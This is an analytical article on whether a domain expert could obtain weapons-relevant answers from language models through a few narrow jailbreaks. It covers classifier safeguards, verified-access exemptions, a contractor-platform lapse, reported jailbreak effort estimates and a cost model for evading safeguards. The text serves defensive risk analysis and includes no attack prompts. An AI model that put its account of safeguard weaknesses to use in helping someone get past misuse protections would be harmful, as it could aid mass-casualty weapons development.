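# Can an expert attacker cause mass casualties with only a few bespoke jailbreaks?

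## Universal and bespoke jailbreaks, and why developers guard against the universal kind first

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, contain extensive knowledge of advanced biology and chemistry, and their developers try to stop people from using it to make weapons. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Developers put most of their effort into preventing universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on the vast majority of blocked questions in a field, so someone who has one can keep using it throughout a project.

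The opposing worry is that some attackers would not need to keep asking. A domain expert, someone with professional training and practical experience in the relevant field, may lack only a few specific pieces of knowledge. In principle, the expert could get each missing answer with a separate bespoke jailbreak, which works for only one question or a few. (Developers usually call these jailbreaks "narrow" or "non-universal".) If a handful of such answers could turn a failed attack into one that causes mass casualties, safeguards aimed at universal jailbreaks would protect least against the most able attackers.

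Developers guard against universal jailbreaks first because of who they think the likely attackers are and what those attackers would need from a model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has written down most of this reasoning, including some of the points it is unsure about.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

Developers layer several safeguards. In an October 2024 entry in the public change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) listed the layers it planned: controls on who gets access, filters that act during a conversation, slower monitoring of what gets past them, and procedures for patching any jailbreaks found.

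Refusal training is the oldest layer and sits beneath all of these. Developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, but this is not very robust on its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of the catastrophic risks from all its models, acknowledges that many effective and widely known universal jailbreaks get around refusal behaviour in most of today's models.

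The next layer is classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic uses a design that its researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They start with plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content, and have a model without safeguards generate example requests and answers of both kinds. They then translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite them in known jailbreak styles, and train the classifiers on the result. One classifier reads what the user sends. Another reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates at each word or word fragment how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high.

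For a jailbreak to work, the request has to pass the first classifier, the model has to be willing to answer, and the answer has to pass the second classifier while still containing what the attacker wanted. Anthropic reports, from limited testing, that most jailbreaks it has seen make the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse.

Classifiers also have drawbacks. Sharma and colleagues' later version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Both increases are tolerable, but they help explain why developers are selective about what they block. Whenever a classifier blocks more, some of the added refusals affect working biologists and chemists, and a system that tried to block every sensitive fact would constantly get in their way.

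Offline monitoring checks stored conversations after the user has received an answer, so the developer can run larger and slower checks. Anthropic called this an important backstop in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Nine months later, in the February report, it wrote that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for weapons-related misuse because the results had not been actionable enough. The practice continues, however. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), from September, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. Account bans are the usual consequence, and McPhillips reported for CNN that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts over work that could support biological weapons.

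Under verified access, developers vet people who have good reasons to ask the questions that classifiers block, then exempt them from the block. According to Anthropic's February report, one large life-sciences company may use up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users hold one, and a separate government product serves people with US security clearances without requiring the classifiers. Since November 2025, large organisations have had to obtain exemptions for named individuals instead of for all their employees. Verified access matters more for experts than for novices because most people with a legitimate claim to an exemption are trained specialists.

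All of this assumes that the layers are switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic admitted in its next risk report, published in August, that the blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the model. Roughly 50,000 people had that access, and none of them needed a universal or bespoke jailbreak to get past the classifiers.

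### How universal is "universal"?

Three definitions of a universal jailbreak are in use, and they cover slightly different attacks. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. Clymer and colleagues, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), define it as an automatic function that restores unrestricted access to the model. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defined it more literally, by whether the same text works across many requests.

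Some jailbreaks meet one of these definitions but not another. A general approach that an attacker must adapt by hand, with some skill, to every new question meets the definition from Sharma and colleagues if it works often enough. It fails the one from Clymer and colleagues because nothing about it is automatic, and it fails the think tank's because the text changes each time. A program that composed a fresh prompt for every question would meet the first two definitions but fail a strict reading of the third. A fixed paragraph that worked on a third of the blocked questions in a field might well count as working on "many requests", but it would fall far short of the vast majority.

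Of the three definitions, the one from Sharma and colleagues seems the most useful for judging danger, because it depends on what the attacker can learn and not on the form of the prompt. Oddly, it implies that someone who could quickly and dependably produce a new bespoke jailbreak for any question would in effect have a universal one. The difference between the two kinds therefore depends partly on how much work each further answer takes.

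Researchers measure universality by scoring a jailbreak on a list of questions. Sharma and colleagues gave 405 invited participants ten questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer them. Anthropic said in February that its standing bounty uses eight questions and pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The payment rises with the number of questions answered, and partial success still earns something. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty for ChatGPT agent offered its top prize for a single prompt that cleared all ten questions and a smaller prize for a team that needed several prompts to do so.

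Jailbreaks vary in the detail they extract as well as in their breadth. Sharma and colleagues set one bar at half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, and a stricter one at roughly equal detail. Participants extracted some harmful information, but none cleared all ten questions at either bar. That is a good result for the defence against a novice who would rely on the model throughout a long project. It is much weaker evidence about someone who needed only the answers that participants did extract, because the test counts an attacker who got three answers out of ten as a failure.

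Anthropic accepts in the February report that the properties that make a jailbreak dangerous "are not binary", and that an attack helps more the more universal it is and the less it damages the model's answers.

The company has since tried to put numbers on the idea, for cybersecurity only. When it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The scale has four axes:

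- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many distinct tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The scores add up to a provisional level between 0 and 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Breadth is one of four considerations, and a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

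The draft lets assessors raise a jailbreak's final level when one specific output is severe enough by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. So, at least in cybersecurity, Anthropic already accepts that a single answer may be serious enough to prompt a response. The draft also lowers the score for capability gain when a jailbreak produces a mixture of good and bad outputs and the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart, presumably because the attacker still has to supply the judgment that the model was supposed to replace. This discount is sensible for a typical attacker, but less obviously right for one who already has that judgment and lacks only a particular fact.

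### Why the novice comes first

The developers' reasoning rests on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of success above what it would be without the model. Sharma and colleagues start from threat models in which the main danger is uplift to non-experts, people who cannot now carry out a complex scientific process but might be able to with a model's help. They list three conditions that they believe must hold before such a person gains much.

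The first is reliability. A novice, someone with at most basic scientific training, usually cannot check a technical claim, so if the model is accurate only some of the time, the novice cannot tell which answers are right.

The jailbreak also has to cover the vast majority of the distinct questions on which the attacker needs guidance. If an untrained person would get stuck at twenty points in a project, a jailbreak that helps with only ten leaves ten more that he cannot be expected to work out alone, so partial success may be of very little use to him.

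The last condition is that the answers must be specific, complete and correct, because general textbook knowledge is not enough for a beginner to act on.

A universal jailbreak supplies all three, because it works reliably, covers nearly everything in the field, and by definition draws out detailed answers. Sharma and colleagues write that such jailbreaks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards". A bespoke jailbreak lacks that coverage, and a novice who had to invent a new one at every sticking point would need skill in manipulating language models as well as the scientific skill he lacks.

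This argument about novices is persuasive, but Sharma and colleagues offer the conditions as beliefs informed by earlier threat modelling and do not test them. Their experiments measure whether people can get past the classifiers, not what an attacker could then accomplish. They also state every condition for non-experts, so the argument does not establish that an expert needs the same three things.

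Anthropic's May 2025 report accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company's name for an enhanced set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic had consulted biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, the non-profit SecureBio and a meeting of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They said the relevant processes demand knowledge and skill, are prone to failure, and often have one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic therefore concluded that most of the ways a model could add to the risk involve help with long processes and repeated interactions. An attacker who needs that kind of help needs a jailbreak that keeps working.

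The remark about bottlenecks is in slight tension with that conclusion. If one or two steps stop most attempts, someone who can manage the rest needs little help beyond those steps. Anthropic reasonably withholds the details of its threat models because publishing them might encourage attempts, so outsiders cannot tell how it weighed the two observations.

Two different exclusions follow from these premises. In the report, Anthropic says the protections are not there to prevent people from extracting single pieces of commonly available information. The announcement published alongside it adds that the ASL-3 measures do not aim "to defend against non-universal jailbreaks". A fact that anyone can look up gives no uplift to experts or novices, so leaving it unguarded adds no risk. A narrow jailbreak, however, might bring out a fact that is hard to find anywhere else, and ignoring that jailbreak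 is justified only if the attacker needs many more like it.

Anthropic notes that its measures may incidentally stop some of the attacks it excludes from their aim. A classifier responds to the content of a conversation, whether or not the attacker could repeat the trick with a different question. The exclusion mostly affects how the company spends its effort: which attacks its bounty rewards most, what counts as a failure in testing, and how fast the engineers patch a given hole.

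Anthropic promises in a footnote to keep reassessing several uncertainties in its threat models, including "the length of model access required to achieve uplift", the number of potential attackers and the complexity of the route to a weapon. The priority given to universal jailbreaks depends on the first of these. If an attacker could get substantial uplift from an afternoon's access instead of months of it, a jailbreak that worked for an afternoon would be enough.

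Scale is another reason to guard against universal jailbreaks first. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders against whom it promised to protect its models from theft. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because the threat models for this level of capability involve large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is a likelier route to that than theft. On this view, the danger comes from a great many people each having a small chance of success. A jailbreak that anyone can copy greatly increases the number of people who might try, while a few employees who might be able to steal a model barely change it. The same reasoning would make a few specialists with private, single-use jailbreaks a low priority, unless any of them is far more likely to succeed than the average member of the larger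 group, as people worried about experts believe.

### Attackers outside the main threat model

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need substantial and persistent guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks if not months. It is therefore most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which preserve the model's full ability and carry over from one question to the next. It is less concerned about methods that work only briefly or spoil the answers, because an attacker would struggle to use them for a long project.

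Anthropic then considers the possibility that the assumption is wrong, and that a non-expert could get a detailed plan from a single session and carry it out with no further help. The company says it is "not in a position to have a confident view" on whether that could work, though it thinks attackers with months to spend would gain much more from continuing assistance. It argues that if short interactions do give significant uplift, the classifiers would still help, because they try to block brief requests as well as long ones, but it concedes that its confidence would then be lower. This is the closest the report comes to the case for bespoke jailbreaks, but it changes only how long the attacker has access to the model, and the attacker is still a non-expert.

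The main scenario is an attacker who finds a publicly known universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search. Anthropic had predicted that such jailbreaks would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of none since launching its upgraded classifiers and bounty in May 2025. But the jailbreaks that its bounty hunters and outside testers found privately had taken longer to fix than the company had hoped. An attacker who needs a bespoke jailbreak to work only a few times can use a short-lived one, and each extra day before a patch makes it more useful.

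Anthropic goes on to list seven other variants, all of which it considers less likely:

| Variant | How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Finds a private universal jailbreak alone | Plausible, but extensive testing turns up few, and most of those degrade the answers |
| 3 | Gets a private universal jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely, since several things would have to go right together |
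| 4 | Exploits a trusted user's exemption | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| 5 | Steals the model itself | Very challenging for most attackers |
| 6 | Uses a stolen copy that someone else has made widely available | Unlikely |
| 7 | Withheld from the public version | Withheld |
| 8 | Gets significant help by none of these routes, for example through questions on seemingly harmless topics | Unlikely, because the classifiers' design limits such tactics |

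The attacker with a few bespoke jailbreaks does not appear in the visible part of this list. Variants 2 and 3 both assume a universal jailbreak. Variant 8 comes closest because it covers anyone who gains a lot without one, but the attacker in its example avoids the blocked questions, whereas the bespoke attacker asks them directly and gets answers. Anthropic may discuss the case in the variant it withheld or in other redacted passages, and readers without the unredacted text cannot rule that out. Such a discussion seems less likely, though, because Anthropic introduces the whole list as ways to obtain *persistent* guidance, which the specialist with three gaps in his knowledge does not want.

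Variant 4 matters more for expert attackers than its place in the table suggests. In its first form, the company approves the attacker as a trusted customer. A specialist with an institutional post would look like a much better candidate for approval than a novice, and once approved might not need jailbreaks of either kind. Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions over time and says its vetting must improve as it does so.

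### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic does discuss experts elsewhere in its documents, under a separate threat model. It sorts chemical and biological capability into two levels, CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist. Anthropic's current policy sets the threshold at AI systems that can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The ASL-3 protections correspond to this level. According to a Benzinga summary on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it now acts as though its models have crossed this threshold.

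CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and its definition has changed. The February report described the threat as moderately resourced actors, including expert-backed teams, who produce something new with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. On May 26, 2026, version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the older threshold. A model now reaches CB-2 when it can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic's test is whether the model would let a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes, complete the whole project from design to use, when without the model (or with only the best models of 2023) the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

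ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party record of changes to companies' documents, notes that Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification and not a change of substance. That is hard to accept fully, because the new wording lowers the threshold in one respect and raises it in another. The harm now needs to be only comparable to that of COVID-19, where before it had to be far greater. But the old description was about assisting expert-backed teams, and a model that gives such a team considerable help without being able to replace a world-leading specialist does not meet the new threshold.

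The expert with a few knowledge gaps fits neither level well. He has far more than the basic technical background in the definition of CB-1. If he works alone or with a few others, on a modest budget and towards a known weapon, he does not fit the definition of CB-2 either. This gap in Anthropic's capability thresholds should not be given too much weight, because the protections it recommends cover more attackers than the definitions do. For CB-1, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that its models do not much raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams", which includes experts as well as novices. For CB-2, it recommends a higher standard, under which even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model *reliably*. That standard again assumes that an attacker needs a reliable jailbreak, but one who wants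 only three answers can put up with a method that often fails.

In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors who wanted to produce novel weapons, and it listed only continued monitoring of capabilities as the safeguard against them. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical document released with those models in June, Anthropic still places Mythos 5 below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thinks that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Experts used to gain little from the models largely because the models' own knowledge was limited. Preventing experts from misusing them now depends more on the safeguards, whose designers had mostly novices in mind.

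## The argument that a few answers are enough for an expert

The strongest argument for worrying about bespoke jailbreaks does not dispute anything that developers believe about novices. It accepts that an untrained attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, as Anthropic expects, and that a jailbreak which works only once or twice would do little for such a person. It concerns a different attacker, an expert for whom five premises hold:

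1. He can already do most of the work.
2. He lacks only a few pieces of knowledge, which a written answer could supply, and he knows which ones.
3. The model can supply them better than any other source open to him.
4. He can get each answer with a bespoke jailbreak at a cost he can bear.
5. He can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

If all five are true of one person, a few answers could make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed, and he would not need a universal jailbreak.

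This attacker has some advantages over the novice. He keeps whatever he learns, even if the developer patches the jailbreak the next day. He may also find some of what he lacks in the literature or from colleagues, and use jailbreaks only for the rest.

### Why the argument needs all five premises

If any premise is false, the argument fails or becomes a different one. An expert who cannot do most of the work himself is still stuck after three good answers, much as a novice is after getting help with ten problems out of twenty. An expert who does not know what he lacks, or who keeps finding that he lacks more, needs help throughout the project. He then needs a jailbreak that keeps working, which developers already defend against.

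If the expert could have learned the same thing from a library or a colleague, the jailbreak gave him little or no uplift. If every answer takes more time or money than he is willing to spend, the safeguards have worked. If he cannot recognise a wrong answer, he has the same reliability problem as a novice, and one confidently stated error could waste more time than the correct answers save.

The argument needs all five premises to hold, so moderate doubt about each one creates much greater doubt about the argument as a whole. If each premise is 80% likely to hold for a given attacker, independently of the others, there is about a 33% chance that all five hold. If each is 50% likely, the chance is about 3%.

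The premises are not really independent. Practical experience makes an attacker more likely to be able to do most of the work and to judge the answers, so those two premises tend to hold together. But a specialist with long experience usually has good access to papers and colleagues, which makes the model less likely to be his best source. Needing the model can also make its answers harder to check. If no other source can fill a gap, no other source can confirm the answer, and he may have to find out by trying it.

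The argument also depends on one person, or a group working together, having both the necessary practical skill and expertise in jailbreaking. Many specialists have the practical skill, and some people are very good at jailbreaking, but the combination is less common. It is still possible, and even a very small number of such attackers could matter when the possible harm is mass casualties.

### Whether the expert knows what he is missing

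People who make this argument tend to assume that an expert attacker has few knowledge gaps, that a written answer could fill them, and that the attacker can identify them. There are reasons to doubt each assumption.

Experts can misjudge what they lack. When a piece of work fails, the expert can usually see that it failed but has to guess why. If he guesses wrong, he will ask the wrong question, and an accurate answer will not help him. If a project draws on several fields, someone with twenty years in one may also be close to a novice in another, where he is least able to list what he does not know.

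An answer may also reveal another gap that the expert cannot close on his own. Suppose he starts with three gaps. If each answer has a 25% chance of revealing one more, he will need four answers on average, and there is a 42% chance that three will be enough. If the chance is 50%, he will need six on average, and there is a 12.5% chance that three will be enough. At 90%, he will need 30 on average, which is about the amount of help that Anthropic expects a novice to need.

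These are illustrations, and the real chance is unknown. It presumably varies a great deal between someone repeating familiar work with one change and someone attempting a kind of work for the first time. But the example shows that whether a few answers are enough depends heavily on this chance, which the attacker himself may be unable to estimate.

The timing of an expert's questions matters as well as their number. He often discovers a new gap in his knowledge only after acting on the previous answer, perhaps weeks later. By then the developer may have patched his earlier jailbreak, and he would then need another. An attacker who can reliably find a new jailbreak whenever he gets stuck has, in effect, a universal one.

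Practical work also raises questions that nobody could have listed beforehand. When a result looks slightly wrong, the attacker needs a conversation about what he did, what he saw and what he should check next. Such a conversation is harder to get through a bespoke jailbreak than a single fact, because it takes many exchanges and the classifiers have a chance to block each one. Some of what he lacks may be tacit knowledge, which no written answer would give him.

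One reply is that an attacker who can do most of the work will also have the experience to solve most unexpected problems himself, so only the few he can't solve count as gaps. A detailed answer might also include something he needed but didn't know to ask for. The premise about his general ability therefore gives some support to the premise about his knowledge gaps, but less outside his own field, where he has no experience to draw on.

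A better reply is that the attacker may have only one obstacle left and may already know what it is. The specialists Anthropic consulted about its ASL-3 protections observed that such processes often have "one or more bottleneck steps". Someone who has completed every other step but repeatedly failed at one does not have to predict what he will need to know. The obstacle may also be one that every specialist in the field could name, though few could say how to get past it.

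This reply holds for some attackers, but the specialists' remark does not show that it holds in general. "One or more" could mean several bottlenecks, and an attacker who solves the worst one may then face the next. A step may also be a bottleneck because it takes skill, and then a written answer would do little to remove it. Anthropic concluded from the same advice that a model would help mainly over many interactions.

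The premise therefore seems most plausible for an expert who is well into a project and is stuck on an obstacle he recognises. It is much weaker for an expert who is still planning, because his list of gaps is mostly a prediction. Attackers who are stuck partway through must be far rarer than those still planning, since they have to have done a great deal of dangerous work without succeeding, giving up or being caught.

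### The exchange about ten hours of jailbreaking

The disagreement appeared publicly in February 2026, in the comments under Holden Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the development of the new version of the policy, but he was writing in a personal capacity. He called the company's resistance to jailbreaks a partial success and thought the company would not have achieved it without something very much like the policy. He described the harm in question as AI helping novices to produce chemical and biological weapons, and he was unsure whether preventing it had deserved all the effort spent on it.

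Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that even partial success was too generous a description. He wrote that "basically all models can be jailbroken with roughly 10 hours of effort". He argued that needing a jailbreak would barely inconvenience anyone serious about building a biological weapon, because ten hours is a tiny fraction of the time the project would take. He thought it at least 75% likely that jailbreaking would remain at most a moderate obstacle.

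In a footnote, Habryka wrote that he considered jailbreaks for a single query the relevant comparison, not universal jailbreaks. It seemed to him that anyone who tried moderately hard could make a single-query jailbreak. Nobody had published a universal jailbreak that was easy to develop, he wrote, and a procedure from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken many months of work to produce one. He added that he had spent perhaps five hours thinking about the subject and might be wrong.

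A commenter whom others in the thread call Drake replied that the case Habryka had cited was an attempt to get help with a chemical weapon. A footnote in Anthropic's announcement of the ASL-3 protections had put chemical weapons out of scope, so the case was not much evidence about the biological safeguards. Drake guessed that comparably useful help with dangerous pathogens would be significantly harder to get, especially past 2026 classifiers.

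The cited case was probably the one described in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a LessWrong post about the models Anthropic released in May 2025. The post reports that the research organisation FAR.AI found a simple "universal jailbreak" in a six-hour test, and it quotes Anthropic's statement that the new measures would at first focus exclusively on biological weapons. If this is the same case, it is also doubtful evidence for Habryka's claim because he was estimating the cost of a jailbreak for a single query rather than a universal one.

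Drake nevertheless agreed that the focus on universal jailbreaks "isn't that well justified" if the attackers have their own in-house jailbreaking effort. He then asked whether anyone had evidence that people could get single-topic biological jailbreaks past current classifiers without an extremely large amount of work. Habryka replied that he had thought his example was such evidence, but that he might be wrong and would think about it more.

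Someone from the team behind the original test, presumably FAR.AI, then confirmed that Drake was right. The team had missed the footnote when it first publicised the result on social media. It later found a way past the biological filters too and reported the vulnerability, which had since been fixed. That follow-up took about 40 person-hours and produced a general method that could extract information in a range of settings. The commenter did not know how likely other such vulnerabilities were.

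The correction removes most of the support for the figure of ten hours, at least for biology, but it weakens Habryka's broader point less. Forty hours, or one working week, would take up 4% of a 1,000-hour project instead of 1%, which would hardly deter an attacker. Because the method was general, an attacker who had found it and wanted only one answer might have needed no more than those 40 hours, provided the answer lay within the range of settings where the method worked. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies gives an even lower figure of about five hours for biological misuse, though this is also for universal jailbreaks.

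However, hours spent on jailbreaking may not be comparable to hours spent on the rest of a project. The 40 hours came from people who test AI safeguards, and a biologist who had never done this might take far longer or fail altogether. The comparison also counts the jailbreaking time only once. If each answer takes ten hours and the project needs 30 answers, the total is 300 hours, or nearly a third of the 1,000-hour project. So Habryka's conclusion depends on the gaps being few, which nobody in the exchange examined.

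Drake's concession about in-house jailbreaking is also limited to what attackers can do, and doesn't address how many answers they need. A group with a skilled jailbreaker might get a few bespoke answers, or it might develop a private universal jailbreak and use it for months. Either way, it would depend much less on methods that others have published. This supports the premise that an attacker can get the answers with manageable effort, but only for a group that has that skill.

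Karnofsky was pessimistic about stopping the most capable attackers. By his account, people generally took the previous version of the policy to mean that, at the next level of capability, Anthropic would have to protect its models against theft by state-backed programmes, and perhaps make them resistant to those programmes' jailbreaks too. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that level within about two years. He saw no plausible way to make the models that robust in that time without pausing AI development or doing something similar in effect. A state programme has far more resources than an expert with three questions, but both are among the attackers against whom a lack of public universal jailbreaks offers the least protection.

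Other participants objected to the remaining premises. One pointed out that even if a jailbreak for a single query took only about ten hours, the attacker would have to send many queries to find it, which would make him much easier to catch. Another asked whether someone who did not already know the answer could pick it out from half a dozen plausible fakes. A third reported that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, seemed to believe he could get around the classifiers, but this participant was not fully confident that Pliny's reply counted as evidence.

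### A safety case that depends on many requests

The exchange on LessWrong was informal, and most of its estimates were guesses. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make a more careful concession on the same point in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They acknowledge that their safety case is difficult to justify for threats where "significant harm can be caused with a small number of requests". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level in a given setting. Theirs is a worked example for an imaginary developer whose model could do serious harm without safeguards.

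This is partly because their argument is about a novice. The attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if he spends more than two weeks on it. The example also assumes, on expert advice, that he gains nothing from more than three successful requests a day. At that rate, two weeks of work would involve 42 requests. The expert with three knowledge gaps could get everything he needed on the first day.

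Clymer and colleagues mention two features of a threat that affect how hard it is to make the case. One is the number of routes to harm. The developer tests the safeguards by having a group of attackers, called a red team, try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. If there are many routes, it is hard to write a set that represents them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing requests that are especially easy to get answered or especially close to harmless uses. If the red team cannot get those answered, it probably cannot get the others answered.

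An expert makes this problem worse because the gaps in his knowledge are particular to him. A set of requests that represents a typical project from beginning to end may contain none of his three questions. If it does, a good overall result could still hide how easy it was to get those three answered. The suggestion to test the questions that are easiest to get answered would help, since the results would give a developer some assurance about all the others. But the developer would have to know which questions those are, across every kind of specialist who might ask.

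The other feature is how quickly the harm follows. The imaginary developer allows itself up to a month to correct a deployment after it sees the risk rising. In one simulation, three months pass between the appearance of a universal jailbreak and the point where the risk exceeds the acceptable level, so a month is soon enough. The paper acknowledges that a developer probably could not respond in time to a much faster threat, and leaves that case open.

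An expert might work on an attack for a year but need the model for only a few evenings. If the developer fixes the safeguards a month after the last of those evenings, the expert already has the answers, even though the attack is still many months away.

Clymer and colleagues concede that this kind of safety case is hard to make if a few requests can cause significant harm, which does not imply that they believe such an attacker exists. Their concession supports the view that evidence about novices and long projects cannot simply be extended to experts, but it provides no evidence for any of the five premises. Because the expert's project is slow, a developer that notices what he asked, even weeks afterwards, can still report him to the authorities while he is working, which would not be possible with a fast attack.

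## How the number of answers needed changes the cost of getting past safeguards

The safety case from Clymer and colleagues includes a small mathematical model that estimates risk from the hours spent jailbreaking. They built it for a novice attacker, but it is also useful for the expert case because it measures safeguards by the time it takes to get past them, which depends on how many answers the attacker needs.

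Classical computer security also rates a system by its work factor, the computational effort an adversary needs to break it (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, *Risk Under Pressure*, 2026). Tests of language models usually measure only how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of tries. A test that allows ten tries therefore gives the same score to a model broken on the first try and a model broken on the tenth.

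### From red-team hours to risk

The developer first times its red team members as they try to get a set of harmful requests answered. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

The developer then plots the number of requests each person got answered against the time they spent, and combines and extrapolates the results. This gives the evasion-cost curve, E(r), the total time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards to obtain r answers. Attackers differ in skill and luck, so E(r) is a probability distribution rather than a single number.

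The model also needs six other estimates:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- T, the distribution of the time that attackers will invest in an attempt
- p_none(t), the chance of success after time t if there is no AI model
- p_pre(t), the same chance if the attacker has the model without safeguards
- Q, the rate at which he would make harmful requests to the model without safeguards

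One equation brings in the safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

On the right-hand side, r/Q is the time it takes to work through r requests when the model answers all of them. On the left, the attacker has made the same requests but has also spent time E(r) on jailbreaking. His chance of success is the same in both cases, so in this equation safeguards delay the model's help but don't reduce it.

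Suppose an attacker would make three requests a day without safeguards, and getting past safeguards adds two-thirds of a day per answer. Getting 90 answers would take him 30 days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes 90 days, and he spends 60 of them jailbreaking, so his chance of success on day 90 is what it would have been on day 30 without safeguards. If he gives up after 30 days, he has only 30 answers, as many as he would have had after 10 days with an unguarded model.

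To get the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over the times that attackers will invest, then multiplies by a and D:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

Here f_T(t) is the probability density of T. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no AI model.

The paper's formula for the second of these risks appears to contain a slip. It uses p_pre, the success curve for the unguarded model, where the definitions require p_none. With p_pre, the developer would be comparing the guarded model with the unguarded one. Safeguards can only delay success in the paper's model, so the uplift could never be above zero, and useless safeguards would score zero. The paper describes uplift as the increase over the existing level of risk, so the formula should use p_none.

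The exercise is meant to inform developers' decisions about release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers helped write the paper, says in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, that developers can make these decisions transparently if they can set thresholds for how well their safeguards perform.

### When separate jailbreaks are cheaper than a universal one

E(r) can have very different shapes depending on the type of jailbreak. If an attacker has an automatic universal jailbreak, E(r) rises steeply and then goes flat, because further answers take almost no extra effort. It keeps rising if he relies on bespoke jailbreaks, since every answer takes more work.

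A simple extension, which is this reference's own and does not appear in the paper, covers both cases. Let a universal jailbreak cost C hours to find, and a bespoke one c hours per answer. An attacker who needs r answers will choose whichever is cheaper:

E(r) = the smaller of C and c × r

Bespoke jailbreaks cost less than a universal one when the number of answers needed, r, is below C/c, the same when r equals C/c, and more when r is higher.

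Suppose each answer takes c = 10 hours to get with a bespoke jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak takes C = 400 hours to find. These numbers are invented, and they put the break-even point at 40 answers. An expert who needs 5 answers uses bespoke jailbreaks and spends 50 hours. A novice who needs 300 answers would spend 3,000 hours that way, so he looks for a universal jailbreak and spends 400.

If the developer makes universal jailbreaks ten times harder to find, the novice's fastest option becomes finding 300 bespoke jailbreaks, which takes 3,000 hours. The expert still needs 50 hours, because he wasn't going to look for a universal jailbreak anyway.

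| Situation | C | c | Expert's cost (5 answers) | Novice's cost (300 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 10 | 50 | 400 |
| Universal jailbreaks ten times harder | 4,000 | 10 | 50 | 3,000 |
| Single answers ten times harder | 400 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Both ten times harder | 4,000 | 100 | 500 | 4,000 |

If the developer makes only single answers harder to get, the time the expert needs rises from 50 hours to 400. Getting the answers one by one would take him 500 hours, so he is better off finding a universal jailbreak. C, the time needed to find one, therefore limits what any defence of single answers can achieve. A developer that neglected universal jailbreaks to concentrate on experts would soon get no further benefit, even against experts.

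Whether this extra work stops an attacker depends on how long the rest of the project takes and how much time he is willing to spend. Suppose that each attacker's project would take 1,000 hours with an unguarded model, and that neither will spend more than 2,000. At the starting values, the expert finishes in 1,050 hours and the novice in 1,400. If universal jailbreaks take ten times as long, the novice would need 4,000 hours and gives up, but the expert still finishes in 1,050. If single answers also take ten times as long, the expert needs 1,500 hours, which is still within his limit. He needs so few answers that he can spend up to 200 hours on each, so to stop him the developer would have to push c above 200 hours and C above 1,000.

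### Which defences raise both costs

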